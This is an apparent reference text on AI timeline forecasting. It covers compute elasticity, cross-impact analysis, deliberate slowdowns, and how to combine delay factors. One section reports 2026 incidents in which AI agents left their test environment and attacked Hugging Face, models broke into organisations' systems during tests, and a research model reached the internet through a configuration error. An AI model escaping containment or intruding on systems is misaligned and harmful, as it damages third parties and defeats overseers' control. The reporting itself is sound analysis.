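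Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 were used to test whether the elasticity of time horizon with respect to training compute is constant. Each comes in several sizes that share the same algorithms but used different amounts of training compute. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers divided compute between model size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling training compute without changing the algorithms lengthens the horizon by about 37%.

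The test supports the arrow from training compute to capability. It can't support the arrow from experimental compute to algorithms, because the algorithms were the same within each family. The case for that arrow relies on the second equation. The historical trends don't settle the question either, because two quantities that both grow at a steady rate will look proportional whether or not one drives the other.

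#### Projected delays

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In those projections, computing power grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The forecast assumes that growth after 2030 continues at the 2029–2030 rate.

AI systems that complete month-long tasks at 50% success arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Those that reach 80% success on the same tasks arrive seven years behind the trend. As in the earlier slowdown calculation, harder milestones are delayed longer.

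The authors checked how much two assumptions matter:

- The largest models in the test fell slightly below the straight line. If extra compute really does lengthen the horizon by less and less, week-long tasks at 50% success arrive seven years late instead of two.
- The main model leaves out human researchers. If they matter and OpenAI keeps hiring at its old pace, halving the growth of computing power cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

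The first check makes a large difference, but it depends on a slight bend at one end of a chart. The second changes little because staff had been growing much more slowly than computing power.

The dates are outdated because they start from a seven-month doubling time, and METR has since measured faster growth. They also rely on one company's spending plan from 2025. A forecaster can still apply the proportional rule to her own trend and her own path for computing power, and the paper's companion website does the conversion. If her baseline already allows for slower compute growth, as the AI Futures Project's model from December 2025 does, she shouldn't add the delay again.

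#### What the model excludes

In this model, experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so extra research labour cannot speed it up. That rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. The paper acknowledges this and says that its forecasts hold only until such a process begins.

Their projection therefore applies only if software does not sustain its own progress. To get an overall forecast for a slowdown, a reader has to combine it with a forecast for the case where software does, weighting each by its probability. That second case is what makes early dates plausible.

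### Algorithms that need scale to pay off

Whitfill and colleagues argue that companies need computing power to discover better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that companies may also need it to benefit from those they have already discovered.

Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find where this gain came from. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. The improvements overlapped, so even within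 algorithms, combining separately measured effects overstates the total gain.

Next they compared designs at different scales and found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat the older LSTM by more as training runs grew. On their fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. They extrapolated a total gain of 3,360 times at the amount of compute notable models typically used in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefit depends on scale: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

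If the same algorithms would have helped much less with the computing power available earlier, part of the progress that forecasters credit to algorithms comes from growth in computing power. A forecaster who splits past progress evenly between the two would underestimate how much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The models had at most 29 million parameters (the numbers set during training), and the extrapolation covers several factors of ten in computing power. The study varied the difference between the two designs' scaling rates by 25% in either direction, holding performance fixed at the small scale where it was measured, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

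Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected ever more computing power and looked for algorithms that would use it. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers could look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. A long shortage would then slow progress less than the past suggests. Nobody has tested this at a leading company, but it is a good reason to treat algorithmic progress as less dependent on computing power in the long run than in the first year or two of a shortage.

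### Whether AI labour can replace computing power

The strongest reason to doubt these projected delays is that AI systems now do much of the research themselves. METR has since found that growth in computing power did not cause the recent acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with a model whose only input is computing power.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how far labour can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu explain that labour and research compute are substitutes if σ is above 1, so more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one increasingly limits the result. At σ = 0, no substitution is possible, which is the bottleneck described earlier.

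The table shows what happens to research effort if labour grows and compute stays fixed. It assumes that the two start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times the effort |
| 1 | 3.2 times the effort | 10 times the effort |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 times the effort | 30 times the effort |

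In the first row, research effort can at most double, however many AI researchers a company runs. In the last row, a shortage of chips for experiments would matter much less. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from data on AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI replacing human researchers but deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

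Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI labour was speeding up progress, but that progress still depended on computing power. Todd reports an estimate that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive in early 2026. He thinks this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. METR later estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its earlier rate, a much larger speed-up.

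Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for progress to keep accelerating without more computing power or staff, each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure since early 2025 is at most about 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive. They think the survey answers are too high, but they also think the return per point is rising, so the recent value could be higher than 9%, which is an average over more than a year.

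AI labour also needs its own chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute running AI coding systems grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. A chip that runs an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. Better models get more research out of each chip, so AI labour can grow faster than the chip supply, but a forecast should still treat the two as linked.

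For the 32-month example, a reasonable forecast would combine three cases. The milestone arrives in month 64 if algorithmic progress depends fully on computing power, in month 43 if it doesn't depend on computing power at all, and earlier still if AI labour speeds it up by more than the baseline assumes. The 2026 evidence supports giving the first case less weight than Whitfill and colleagues' model does, but not dropping it.

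### Recording the links in a cross-impact matrix

A diagram shows which links exist, but the forecaster still needs a way to turn them into probabilities. The forecasters Theodore Gordon and H. Hayward published one in 1968, called cross-impact analysis:

1. List the events and estimate each one's probability by a set year.
2. Make a table with a row and a column for every event. In each cell, enter how strongly the row's event would change the probability of the column's event, from −1 to 1.
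3. Pick an event at random and use a random number to decide whether it happens.
4. If it happens, adjust the probabilities of the events that are still undecided.
5. Continue until every event is decided. Repeat the whole process many times and count how often each event and each combination occurred.

For an event with probability P, the adjustment in step 4 is

P' = P + S × (t − m)/t × P × (1 − P).

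S is the strength from the table, t is the number of years until the set year, and m is the number of years until the first event. An event that happens late has less time to affect the others. The factor P × (1 − P) keeps the result between 0% and 100%.

Example (an illustration, with invented numbers):

| If this happens | First estimate | Effect on funding | Effect on factories | Effect on electricity |
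|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors cut funding | 25% | – | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| Chip makers cancel factories | 20% | 0 | – | −0.3 |
| Electricity shortages delay data centres | 40% | 0 | 0 | – |

A cut in funding makes electricity shortages less likely because fewer data centres compete for the supply. To keep the arithmetic short, the forecaster takes the events in the order of the table and assumes each happens at the start.

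If funding falls, the chance that chip makers cancel factories rises from 20% to 32.8% (0.20 + 0.8 × 0.20 × 0.80). Counting all the combinations gives overall chances of 25% for a funding cut, 23% for cancelled factories and 35% for electricity shortages. The chance of both a funding cut and cancelled factories is 8.2%, compared with 5% if the two were independent.

#### Criticisms of the method

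The new figure of 23% for cancelled factories counts the risk of a fall in funding twice. If the forecaster's first estimate of 20% was her overall probability, it already included that risk. The method raises the probability when funding falls but doesn't lower it when funding holds up, so the average rises. To keep the overall figure at 20%, she has to use 15.7% when funding holds up (0.25 × 32.8% + 0.75 × 15.7% = 20%).

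The adjustment formula is also arbitrary, and it can't represent strong links. Even at full strength, it raises a 20% probability only to 36%, so it can't reproduce the first dependence example in this reference, where a fall in funding raised the chance of factory cuts from 20% to 50%. It is better to ask for the conditional probability directly, as later versions of the method do.

Forecasters can also disagree about whether the cells record causal effects or conditional probabilities. The zero for the effect of cancelled factories on funding is right if they record causal effects. But if the overall chance of cancelled factories is 20%, learning that factories were cancelled should raise the probability of a funding cut from 25% to 41% (8.2 / 20), because a funding cut is a likely reason for the cancellations. Someone who reads the cells as conditional probabilities would therefore find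 the zero inconsistent with the +0.8 in the row above.

The matrix covers only pairs of events and only their probabilities. It can't show that a chip shortage stops mattering when electricity is even scarcer, so the forecaster has to estimate the delay for each important combination separately. The number of cells also grows quickly, from six for three events to 90 for ten, so with a long list she can first mark every cell with a plus, a minus or a zero, then estimate conditional probabilities only for the few links strong enough to change the forecast.

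## Regulation and deliberate slowdowns

The chance of a deliberate slowdown, in which companies and governments develop AI more slowly than is technically possible, depends on the pace of progress that the forecaster is trying to predict. Companies and governments choose their policies after watching AI progress and reading forecasts of it, whereas an earthquake at a chip plant is equally likely at any pace. The forecaster therefore can't apply one probability of a slowdown to every date. She also has to find out whether the forecast she starts from already allows for slowdowns.

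### From capability to incidents to pauses

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. According to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), these incidents led more than 1,000 technology workers to sign a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown.

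In early August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, its next major model, and paused some work on it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* describes this as one of the first times a developer publicly held back a model for security reasons. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's concern to the Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible abilities. On August 31, Anthropic announced a partial pause covering its external cyber evaluations and its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

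In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), then called on the whole industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He thought that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

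Later in September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary.

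### What has happened since October

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after using teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments and fixing the flaws they found (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The next slowdown came on November 30, when Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, until at least January. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it. Rising capability can therefore lead to a pause even when nothing has gone wrong.

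On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. By December 2, leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft had also called for limits on the most advanced AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

These calls are weaker evidence of a long slowdown than they may seem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still describes a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, accuses him of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. Progress had not slowed either. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in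 speed. Scripps News reported that the data behind this finding ran from mid-August to late October, a period that included Amodei's first essay.

OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, and Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks. The events of 2026 show that companies will stop for weeks when their models alarm them, but they are much weaker evidence about whether anyone would accept the year or two that Amodei wanted.

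### Why a pause can be longer than the delay

A company that shelves a release can keep using the model for its own research. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone is reached as soon as a company has such a system in-house, so shelving a release delays it only indirectly, for example through lost revenue. The expert panel's definition of AGI requires the system to be on the market, so if the release is the last step, postponing it by a year delays that milestone by a year.

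A pause in training can affect both milestones, but its length doesn't reliably predict the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's smaller research projects continue and will make up only part of the lost time. Chips also keep arriving during a pause, so the next training run can be larger than it would have been.

The delay can also outlast the pause. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. At OpenAI, many tasks stayed on hold after the two-week pause because their computing environments did not yet meet the new security standards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports "significant costs and delays to frontier research" from this work.

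#### When only one company stops

Most milestones arrive when any company reaches them, so a pause at the leading company matters only until the next one catches up.

Example (an illustration, with invented numbers):

Without a pause, the leading company would reach the milestone in month 24 and its closest rival in month 27. If only the leader pauses for six months, it arrives in month 30, but the rival still arrives in month 27, so the milestone is three months late. If both pause for six months, the milestone is six months late.

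The title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that rivals did not all slow down together in 2026. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Companies can't simply agree to slow down, because competition law may treat such an agreement as a cartel. *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, from UA.News' Chinese edition, reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. The forecaster therefore needs one probability for a pause at a single company and another, probably much lower, for an industry-wide slowdown that governments permit or require.

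#### How much a waiting period costs

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it to improve future models. Amodei wants a law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

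A 90-day wait does not delay the next model by 90 days, because researchers can go on using the previous one. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − 1/k) days.

| Speed of research with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the old speed | 3 days | 18 days |
| 2 times the old speed | 7 days | 45 days |

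The costs of complying with regulation apply to each new generation of models. The same rule delays the milestone more when AI is speeding up research more, so the pace of progress can affect both the probability of a policy delay and its length.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". OpenAI had already announced its first pause on Astra by then. In November, Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown" when they forecast a SAR in 2027.

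Anthropic's six-week delay breaks the August condition, because the company could have started sooner, but it probably doesn't break the November condition, which rules out only substantial slowdowns.

A forecast's label can hide its assumptions. The August dates come from forecasts labeled "all-things-considered", which a reader could easily take to include government action. These forecasts allow for things the model leaves out, but they still assume that companies go as fast as they can.

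The effect of a slowdown on these forecasts depends on when it starts. The August medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. If all AI development stopped for two years from January 2028, Kokotajlo's median would not change, because he gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before the halt. Halstead's median would move to January 2031 and Lifland's to January 2032.

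#### Forecasts that change the outcome

In the same post as their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier AI development, ideally across the industry. Zvi reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano also predicts very rapid progress and has called for a pause. Zvi adds that timelines will lengthen if companies or governments act together.

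If such calls succeed, the milestone will probably not arrive in 2027, but that will not show the November forecast was wrong. The condition could also excuse a forecast whose date was too early, since there will almost always be some pause to point to. Forecasters can prevent this by stating in advance how long a slowdown must last, and how many companies it must involve, to count as substantial.

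### Removing the condition

To turn a forecast that assumes no slowdown into an overall one:

1. Work out the smallest slowdown that would break the condition.
2. Divide the forecast into cases according to how fast AI could technically progress.
3. For each case, estimate the chance of a slowdown that starts before the milestone would arrive, and the delay it would cause.
4. Apply the delay within each case, then average across the cases.

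Example (an illustration, with invented numbers):

Without a slowdown, the milestone is equally likely to arrive in two years or in six. A slowdown has a 30% chance overall and would delay the milestone by two years. The table compares a slowdown that is equally likely in both cases with one that happens only in the two-year case, where its probability is 60%.

| | No slowdown | 30% chance in either case | 60% chance in the fast case only |
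|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives after 2 years | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| Arrives after 4 years | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Arrives after 6 years | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| Arrives after 8 years | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Chance of arrival within 3 years | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| Average arrival time | 4.0 years | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |

The average delay is 0.6 years (0.3 × 2) in both of the last two columns, but the chance of arrival within three years differs by 15 percentage points. Just adding 0.6 years to each date would give 2.6 and 6.6 years and leave that chance at 50%.

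The two cases are also closer together in the last column than in the one before it, because slowdowns there push back only the early dates. Ignoring this dependence makes the forecast too wide, whereas ignoring the dependence between chip orders and power contracts, which came from a common cause, made it too narrow.

#### The condition changes the odds

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a slowdown and a 50% chance that progress is otherwise fast enough for AI to arrive within three years. If slowdowns are independent of the pace, the chance of arrival within three years is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. If slowdowns happen only when progress is fast, the chance is 20%, because the 30% chance of a slowdown comes entirely out of the 50% chance of fast progress. The law of total probability gives the same answer if the chance of arrival given no slowdown is set to 29% (20/70) instead of 50%. It is lower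 because learning that there was no slowdown makes slow progress more likely.

The 50% is the chance that AI would progress fast if nobody slowed it down, while the 29% is the chance that AI progressed fast if it turns out that nobody slowed it down. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are of the first kind, because they project what is technically possible. A reader can put them straight into the formula only if she thinks that slowdowns are equally likely at every pace of progress.

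#### Are slowdowns more likely when progress is fast?

The 2026 pauses suggest that slowdowns depend on how capable AI is, at least when companies initiate them. OpenAI paused after its agents attacked Hugging Face and after an evaluation of Astra, and Amodei named faster progress as a reason for slowing down. If AI were weaker, these triggers would come later or not at all.

Laws, by contrast, could be more likely to cause a slowdown if the milestone is further away, because legislation takes time. If the milestone arrives in 2027, Congress may not act before then. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and notes that calls for restrictions are growing, but a bill still has to pass and regulators have to write the rules. If the slowdown in the example had a 60% chance of happening in the slow case and no chance in the fast case, the probability of arrival within three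 years would stay at 50%.

So any figure from 20% to 50% is consistent with the same overall chance of a slowdown and the same average delay. For dates in the next year or two, a forecaster should give most weight to company pauses, which have been short so far. For later dates, laws and international agreements matter more, and they could last much longer.

A slowdown that follows fast progress also reduces how much news should change the forecast. Suppose news raises the forecaster's probability of the fast case from 50% to 80%. Without slowdowns, the chance of arrival within three years rises by 30 points. With a 60% chance of a slowdown in the fast case, it rises by only 12 points, from 20% to 32%. The overall chance of a slowdown rises from 30% to 48%, and if she left it at 30%, she would move her forecast too far.

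#### Forecasts that already include a slowdown

A forecast needs an adjustment for policy delays only if it doesn't already account for them. In the example, the 20% already includes the chance of a slowdown, so applying the 60% again would count the slowdown twice and lower the forecast to 8%.

The expert panel's date of 2050 already reflects the chance of a slowdown that the panellists, who answered before the Hugging Face attack, had in mind. A reader who thinks a slowdown has become more likely since then can adjust for the increase, but adding the whole effect of a slowdown would count most of it twice. Similarly, a trend through late 2026 already reflects a few short pauses, so a baseline that extends it needs no adjustment for more pauses of the same length and frequency.

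### Policies that act through chips and electricity

Some policies slow AI development by limiting computing power. If a forecaster has already accounted for that limit under chips or electricity, she counts the same shortage twice when she also lists it under "regulation".

Limits on data centres are the simplest example. In November 2026, Scripps News carried a headline about voters electing governors to curb data centres. If a state such as Texas stops connecting new ones to its grid, AI companies have less electricity than they planned for. The forecaster should record the pause as one possible cause of an electricity shortage, because any estimate of how many data centres will open late may already allow for such pauses.

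The pause may also have no effect at all, if chips are scarcer than electricity.

A law that caps the computing power companies may use to improve their models works the same way, and matters only if the cap is below what they could otherwise use. Amodei prefers a law that blocks models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. That kind of law limits which models companies may train, so it needs its own entry. Following safety rules can also take computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and that increase belongs under computing power too.

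#### Export controls

Export controls on chips are harder to classify because they can affect a forecast in two ways. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi lists Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as measures that Amodei supports. Amodei also wants to limit China's remote access to data centres abroad.

If a forecast counts a milestone no matter which company reaches it, controls on chip sales to China may cause little delay while American companies are ahead. During a chip shortage, the controls could even bring the date forward, because chip makers may sell the same chips to American buyers. In a forecast about Chinese companies, the same controls would push the date back.

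Export controls could also make a slowdown in the United States more likely. Amodei argues that the country has enough of an advantage, and enough other ways to restrain China, to take reasonable precautions. If the controls increase that advantage, they weaken one of the main objections to slowing down. A forecaster should estimate the probability that the controls pass once, count their effect on chip supply under computing power, and assume a higher chance of a slowdown if they pass.

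#### Effects on funding

A long slowdown could also reduce investment in chips and data centres. Nvidia's Jensen Huang doesn't think the industry needs to slow down, and UA.News points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company. Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argues that slowing down would help AI companies financially, because each new model costs more than the last.

Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced its delay, but this is weak evidence that investors approve, because a broker also began recommending the shares that day and the company joined an MSCI stock index. If the forecaster expects a long slowdown to cut funding, she should count the resulting loss of computing power in the delay she attributes to the slowdown, and leave it out of her separate estimate for a fall in funding.

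## Combining the factors into one distribution

Once the forecaster has estimated the size of each factor and found the links among them, she can combine them into one distribution of dates. A common shortcut is to multiply each factor's delay by its probability and sum the results. This gives the right average only if the delays add up when several factors happen together, and it doesn't give her the spread of dates.

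### Two factors combined in four ways

Example (an illustration, with invented numbers):

Two factors each have a 30% chance of happening, and each would delay the milestone by 12 months. The table shows the extreme cases. "Always together" means either both happen or neither does. "Full overlap" means both together cause the same 12-month delay as one alone. The standard deviation measures how widely the delay varies around its average.

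| | Average delay (months) | Standard deviation (months) | Chance of no delay | Chance of a 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, delays add up | 7.2 | 7.8 | 49% | 9% |
| Always together, delays add up | 7.2 | 11.0 | 70% | 30% |
| Independent, full overlap | 6.1 | 6.0 | 49% | 0% |
| Always together, full overlap | 3.6 | 5.5 | 70% | 0% |

Dependence alone changes only the spread. In the first two rows the average stays at 7.2 months, but the chance of losing two years more than triples. Overlap lowers the average, and it lowers it further when the factors tend to happen together, because overlap only matters when both occur. For any two factors,

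average delay = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ − o × P(both).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities, d₁ and d₂ are the separate delays, and o is how many months shorter the joint delay is than d₁ + d₂. In the table, o is 0 or 12 months and P(both) is 9% or 30%.

She can use the formula to decide which estimates to spend time on. If o is close to zero, she can get the average right without knowing how the factors depend on each other, though she still needs to know this to get the spread right. If o is large, a wrong guess about dependence also changes the average.

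It also shows why correlation alone is not a reason to count factors for less. A smaller total delay is right when two factors are shortages of the same input, but when two delays add up, she should keep the total and widen the distribution.

### A speed-up and a slowdown together

When two factors both change the growth rate, the effect of one depends on whether the other has happened. In the earlier example, eight doublings of four months each take 32 months. One factor could double the growth rate from the start, and another could halve it from month 12.

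| | Arrival (month) |
|---|---|
| Neither factor | 32 |
| Speed-up only | 16 |
| Slowdown only | 52 |
| Both, if she adds the two shifts | 36 |
| Both, worked out step by step | 20 |

With the speed-up, AI completes six doublings in the first 12 months, leaving two when the slowdown begins. At half speed, each of those takes four months, so the milestone arrives in month 20. Adding the shifts gives 32 − 16 + 20 = 36 months, which is too high because the slowdown now adds four months instead of 20, as most of the progress happens before it begins.

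Together, the two factors bring the milestone forward by a year, but the shortcut gives a four-month delay. Multiplying the proportional changes is also wrong, since 32 × (16/32) × (52/32) gives month 26 instead of month 20.

The earlier formula still applies, with o = 36 − 20 = 16 months. With a 50% chance of each factor occurring, the average arrival is month 30 if the factors are independent, month 26 if they always occur together, and month 34 if they never do. The shortcut gives month 34 in all three cases. So when factors interact, dependence changes the average as well as the spread.

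Because the factors interact, the speed-up also has no single contribution. It saves 16 months if the forecaster counts it first and 32 months if she counts it after the slowdown. Averaging over the two orders gives 24 months saved by the speed-up and 12 lost to the slowdown, which add up to the correct total. These averages are a reasonable way to explain a forecast to someone else, but the forecaster can't reuse them for a different list of factors.

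The safe procedure is to combine the growth rates first and convert the result into a date once, at the end.

### Conditions that must all hold

Some forecasters list the conditions that must hold for the milestone to arrive by a set year, then multiply their probabilities. If five conditions each have a 70% chance, the chance that all five hold is 17% if they are independent (0.7⁵) and 70% if they either all hold or all fail. If each condition tends to fail when the others hold, the chance could be as low as zero.

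The correct product uses conditional probabilities. For three conditions,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

This is exact whatever the dependence. The difficulty lies in estimating the later terms.

Example (an illustration, with invented numbers):

AI research has a 50% chance of going well. Each of the five conditions has a 90% chance of holding if it does and a 50% chance if it doesn't, so each has a 70% chance overall.

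The chance that all five conditions hold is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.5⁵, or 31%, nearly twice the 17% for independent conditions. The probability of each condition, given that the earlier ones hold, rises from 70% to 76%, 81%, 84% and 87%, because each condition that holds makes it more likely that research is going well. A forecaster who writes 70% five times has either assumed that the conditions are independent or forgotten to update on the earlier ones.

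### The 2023 estimate for 2043

The best-known forecast of this kind, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), came from an essay contest held by Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the probability of each of ten steps and multiplied them. Their milestone was AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. The contest's judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%.

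| Step | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn tasks faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Companies build enough chip factories and power plants | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
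| AI systems don't themselves cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders insist that each figure is conditional on the earlier steps. This raises some estimates, because they expect chip factories and power plants to be built far faster in a world on track for AGI than in the world as it was when they wrote. It lowers others, because they think governments would be more likely to regulate and rival countries more likely to start a war if AGI were close.

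#### How they linked chips and power

For the fifth step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered seven levels of need, which they thought equally likely. For each level, they estimated the chances of making enough silicon wafers (the discs that factories cut into chips) and of building enough power plants.

| Wafers needed | Gigawatt power plants needed | Enough wafers | Enough power | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
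| Under 100,000 | Under 1 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 1 million | 10 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 10 million | 100 | 50% | 67% | 34% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 10% | 33% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 5% | 5% | Under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 10,000 | 2% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Average | | 51% | 57% | 46% |

The correct figure is 46%, not the 29% that multiplying the two averages would give, because both chances depend on how much computing AGI needs. The world will probably have enough of both if AGI needs little computing, and probably enough of neither if it needs a great deal.

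Even here, the estimate is not fully conditioned on the earlier steps. The fifth step assumes the third, in which AGI costs less than $25 an hour, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include a share of the training cost in that price. A billion wafers would hold about 50 billion chips, which would cost $800 trillion at roughly $16,000 each, the price they give for an Nvidia chip in 2023. They imagine a trillion hours of AI work a year, so the chips would cost about $160 per hour of work over five years. The two highest levels of need are therefore hardly compatible with the third step. Dropping them raises the 46% to about 64%.

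This changes the final result only from 0.4% to about 0.6%. But making the same mistake in several steps would multiply the error, and forecasters can easily make it even when they are trying not to.

#### The multiple-stage fallacy

Years earlier, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had given a name to the ways in which such estimates go wrong, the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his three complaints:

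- People multiply absolute probabilities where they need conditional ones. Even those who know better don't change their minds enough when they only imagine that the earlier stages succeeded.
- People overlook alternative routes, so some of the listed stages don't have to happen.
- People tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look improbable. Someone who wants a low answer will be tempted to add stages.

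Yudkowsky's example was the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Six stages at 50% each multiply to less than 2%. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages using his existing view of Trump, when he should have asked what he would believe about Trump after watching him win the earlier ones.

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death to revive them later, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities had been conditional. He had given little weight to the risk that simulating a frozen brain would be too expensive, for example, because a world where the earlier steps had succeeded would have very cheap computers. He agreed that imagining those earlier successes is hard, which is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He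 also admitted that his first version had so many entries for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman defends the method in general by arguing that breaking a question into stages makes people think through each one, and that businesses get fairly good results when they estimate sales this way, from first visit to purchase. He is also right that two bad examples don't show whether the method usually helps or hurts, but the comparison with sales is weak. A business can measure what share of customers moves from each stage to the next, while a timeline forecaster has to imagine every conditional probability after the first few, and Yudkowsky expects the error to arise there.

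#### How far the objection applies

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argue that their framework is fair because its steps are general enough to cover many routes and the estimates are conditional.

Their ten figures have a geometric mean of 58% and multiply to 0.4%. Ten steps at 79% would give about 10%, and ten at 93% would give about 50%. A forecaster would find it hard to defend 58% over 79% for any single step, but choosing the lower figure at all ten lowers the result 25-fold. The 0.4% is therefore far less certain than two or three of the individual estimates might suggest.

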